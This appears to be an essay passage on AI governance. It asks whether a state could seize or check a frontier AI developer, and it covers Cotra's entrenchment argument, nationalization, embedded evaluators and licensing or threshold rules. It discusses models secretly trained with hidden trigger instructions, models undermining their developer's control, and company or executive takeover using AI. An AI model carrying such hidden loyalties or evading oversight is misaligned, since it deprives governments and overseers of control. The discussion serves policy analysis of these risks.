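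A state that seized a model might not be able to rely on it. Someone at the developer could have trained it to behave normally until it received a particular instruction, and testers might not discover this. The British government had an easier problem when it took over the East India Company's army in 1858, because the unhappy soldiers objected openly.

Officials also lack many of the skills they would need. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. A state could keep the developer's staff, as it kept the train crews, but if they resigned, researchers who understand a leading model would be harder to replace than engine drivers.

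On the evidence of 2026, a late takeover of an American AI developer would be difficult but possible. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company asked a judge for help, which suggests it could not defy the government on its own.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra explains how this dependence could be reversed if AI research speeds up sharply:

1. People come to need AI for protection against AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers need it to find security flaws before attackers do, and auditors may need it to catch fast, subtle fraud. Eventually every army depends on it.
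2. The leading developers are only months apart. But if AI does most of the research on better AI, far more progress fits into those months. A company slightly ahead when AI catches up with human researchers could soon have a system vastly more capable than any competitor's.
3. Only the leader's AI can then defend people against the leader's AI, so the police and the military have to rely on that company.
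4. If the company has trained its AI to follow its own values or its chief executive's orders, the government is in the position of a state run by foreign double agents.
5. Alternatively, the company sells its best AI to nobody and uses it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

The company entrenches itself through dependence in the fourth step and through force in the fifth. In both cases, the government would keep its legal authority, but its orders might have no effect.

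Cotra says the argument is conditional. Its second step depends on how fast AI improves once it can do the research. Cotra sees "a good chance" of such a lead and calls the secret weapons plausible.

The route through dependence is probably slower than the argument implies. Armies take years to adopt new systems, and a general whose current system works has little reason to hand everything to one supplier in a few months. At that pace, officials would have time to notice the danger, but a serious attack by someone else's AI could make the military hurry. The route through secret weapons avoids this delay because the company needs no customer.

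### Would the government act first?

In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, calls partial or full nationalization a much more likely outcome. American politicians were discussing it. On June 5, 2026, the day the essay appeared, President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would have donated shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders, usually an opponent of the president, was also open to partial public ownership, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). In October, Ackerman demanded full nationalization and compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

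Shares are weak evidence that the government would act first, because the owner of a tenth of a company receives a tenth of any dividends but cannot decide what the company trains its models to do. The export order of June 12 is better evidence because it took effect immediately, but it concerned products that Anthropic had already put on sale. To act first against the company in Cotra's scenario, officials would have to know about a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

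Rivals might also stay close enough to keep any one company from dominating. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Cotra accepts that competitors are close, but a lag of a few months stays harmless only if rivals copy each advance faster as research speeds up. The government also needs a close competitor that it can use, and the American military could hardly entrust its defenses to a Chinese developer.

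The best reply is that even a brilliantly designed weapon has to be built somewhere. Factories take time to build and are hard to hide, and until they are finished the government can cut off the company's electricity. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a company might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. That would take manufacturing far more automated than anything in 2026. For the next few years, the state's ability to physically shut a company down is a strong protection, as long as the state can still do without the buildings it might have to switch off.

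### Evidence that would decide between them

Several measurements would show whether Cotra or the critics are closer to the truth:

- **The gap in ability.** Testers could give the leader's best internal model and its nearest rival's the same tasks every few months. If the rival stays three months behind but fails at more and more of what the leader can do, Cotra's second step is happening.
- **The time between internal use and sale.** A growing interval would mean that outsiders know less about what the leader has.
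- **Dependence on one supplier.** The police and the armed forces could practice working for a month without a given company's AI, and find out what breaks.
- **Hidden loyalties.** One team could train a secret instruction into a model and another could try to find it. If searchers usually succeed, a government could seize a model with more confidence.

Most of this information is inside the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up was already above two. The evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, and the difference between that and two hardly matters. A government deciding when to act would want the private version, because it includes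 the doubts about the public claim.

### Too much power for the president

If a government took over the leading developer early and completely, it would own the system Cotra worries about and also have an army, and no higher authority could then take that power back.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a ruler could become entrenched this way. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can desert them. An automated police force and civil service would remove that check. One danger is therefore a "self-coup", in which people already in office use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Linch, who expects nationalization, also worries about this, because the executive branch could end up deciding what values developers train into their models.

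In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control more generally. He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. Americans regulated railroad rates without permanently putting the president in charge of the railroads, and most people would now call that a success.

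The danger from the executive branch was already visible in 2026, when the administration kept its rules for early access to new models secret. A federal judge found that it had also tried to punish Anthropic for criticizing it. An administration that behaved this way with limited powers would be a risky owner of the most capable AI in the world. But a government too weak to overrule a developer would leave the same power with an unelected chief executive. Entrenchment by a government is probably harder to reverse than entrenchment by a company, so it is safer to give officials power over developers while leaving courts and legislators able to stop those officials.

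### Measures to take before a crisis

Writers have proposed several ways to save time in advance. The table shows which part of the delay each would mainly shorten.

| Measure | Delay it mainly shortens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must sell the models they use internally | Recognition | Outsiders can test what the leader has |
| Models trained to obey the law | Contest | The company cannot use its AI to resist a lawful order |
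| An agreed trigger point | Recognition | Officials have decided beforehand what counts as an emergency |
| Better AI for civil servants | Capacity | Agencies can check companies' work sooner |
| Licenses that expire | Decision | The company loses its permission if nobody acts |
| Thresholds that trigger duties | Decision | The duties begin without a new vote |
| Assessors inside companies | Recognition | Outsiders see models before release |

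The first two proposals are Cotra's. The first would require a company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. This would narrow the leader's advantage, because competitors and the government could use the same model. But in April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because it was good at hacking, and under this rule the company would have had to sell it to anyone, including hackers, or stop using it. A safer version would offer such models only to the government and approved buyers. The law would also have to limit the price, or a company could comply by setting a price no one could pay. Congress addressed a similar problem when it required railroads to charge reasonable rates.

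Under the second proposal, companies would train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. This addresses the double-agent problem directly. It is less clear what such a model should do when the law is disputed. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to follow both the Constitution and the president, which then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide in advance how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Both proposals also need an outsider to check that companies comply.

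MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if AI improves in modest steps, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They propose agreeing now on a trigger point, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also want governments to remove the rules that keep officials in sensitive jobs from using the best AI, and to train those officials early.

Another of their suggestions is to make agreements now, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning a race to the most powerful AI and taking everything. Its leaders would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, which has the same average value without the risk of getting nothing. The United States might also give up an 80% chance of everything for a certain 80%. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone in a country might now accept a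 law that stops any small group from seizing the government, but the people about to gain such power would fight it later. An early agreement would therefore shorten both the decision delay and the contest delay if anyone could make it binding, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard.

A state could issue licenses that expire, as the East India Company's charters did. A developer might need a new license every two years to train its largest models, so inaction by a divided legislature would no longer favor the company. The term would have to be short, because a company could change a great deal during a twenty-year license if technology sped up. A deadline also achieves little when ministers are busy and friendly to the company, as Parliament's review of 1793 shows. And if officials could refuse a renewal for any reason, they could use that power to punish critics. Published conditions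 and an appeal to an independent court would reduce that risk, but would lengthen the delay while a company contests a decision.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license and audit private regulators. The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and companies would have to hire one of the licensed regulators. Competing regulators would then develop the technical tools that public agencies lack. This could shorten the capacity delay considerably, but a regulator that companies choose and pay has a reason to please them, so the government would need enough expertise to catch a lenient one. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would cover.

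### Outside assessors in AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and cited the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The next month six people from METR began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

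Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while only the company is using it. The kind of hidden lead Cotra fears would also be easiest to see from inside the company.

Publication terms for evaluators have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's assessment of its August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not remove anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the company has no veto under the new arrangement. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the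 company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four organizations. One of them, Transluce, will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses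 to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

The most serious objection is that assessors have no power of their own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, and that METR shares a research center with staff from AI companies. The October terms ended the veto, which met only part of this objection. The law backs every request a bank supervisor makes. METR cannot summon witnesses or demand records, which even the weak railroad commission of 1887 could do.

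The companies and assessors acknowledge some of these problems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist for what assessors should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to pay them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

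So the assessors of 2026 can shorten the recognition delay if someone in government reads their reports and acts on them. A law could make the assessors much more useful by giving them a right of entry and requiring them to report to a public agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has inspectors with offices at nuclear plants who report to its regional administrators. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, recommends following this example for AI.

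### Rules that come too early

Every measure taken before a crisis is subject to the Collingridge dilemma. A government that acts early enough to avoid entrenchment still knows little about the technology's effects, so it may regulate the wrong thing.

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited the vehicle's speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that members were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons and had already caused fatal accidents. Carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied for the law. Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk ahead, and the low speed limits stayed. By the 1890s these rules were also holding back light motor cars,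 and Parliament did not lift them until 1896. It took 31 years to undo that mistake, as long as it had needed to control the East India Company. Some writers blame the law for Britain's slow start in car making, though that is harder to prove.

AI rules can become outdated much faster. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost over $100 million. One projection put the cost of that much computing at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below $100 million after about sixteen months, and the law would not have covered a new model trained with that amount of computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the limit on calculations, but not the one in dollars. DeepSeek's R1 model, released a few months after the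 veto, took about 3% of the bill's limit on calculations to train, yet it beat leading models released shortly before it on one test of ability.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes the opposite error. As the best models improve, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models, including those of small companies that cannot afford to comply. Ball would regulate the few leading companies instead of particular models, since a company changes less from month to month than its products do. This also suits a state trying to regain control, because it wants to control a company's power. However, Ball's plan is voluntary. Developers that accept private oversight receive protection from some lawsuits, and a company confident enough to defy the government might decline.

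Thresholds could measure power more directly. A law might impose duties on any company whose AI the armed forces could not replace within, say, ninety days, regardless of how much computation went into it. Liu proposes something similar for robots, in which standard reports would show where companies use them and measures would start when the reports showed a certain effect. Officials would have to gather accurate figures, and companies would try to stay just under the threshold, but such a rule would still make sense if the technology changed.

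The dilemma is less of a problem for precautions that help against many dangers. A government doesn't need to know which company will cause trouble, or how, to practice shutting down a data center safely, hire people who understand the models, and keep a second supplier ready. But these precautions cost money every year, and an official who pays for a second supplier can't show any benefit until the first one refuses to cooperate.
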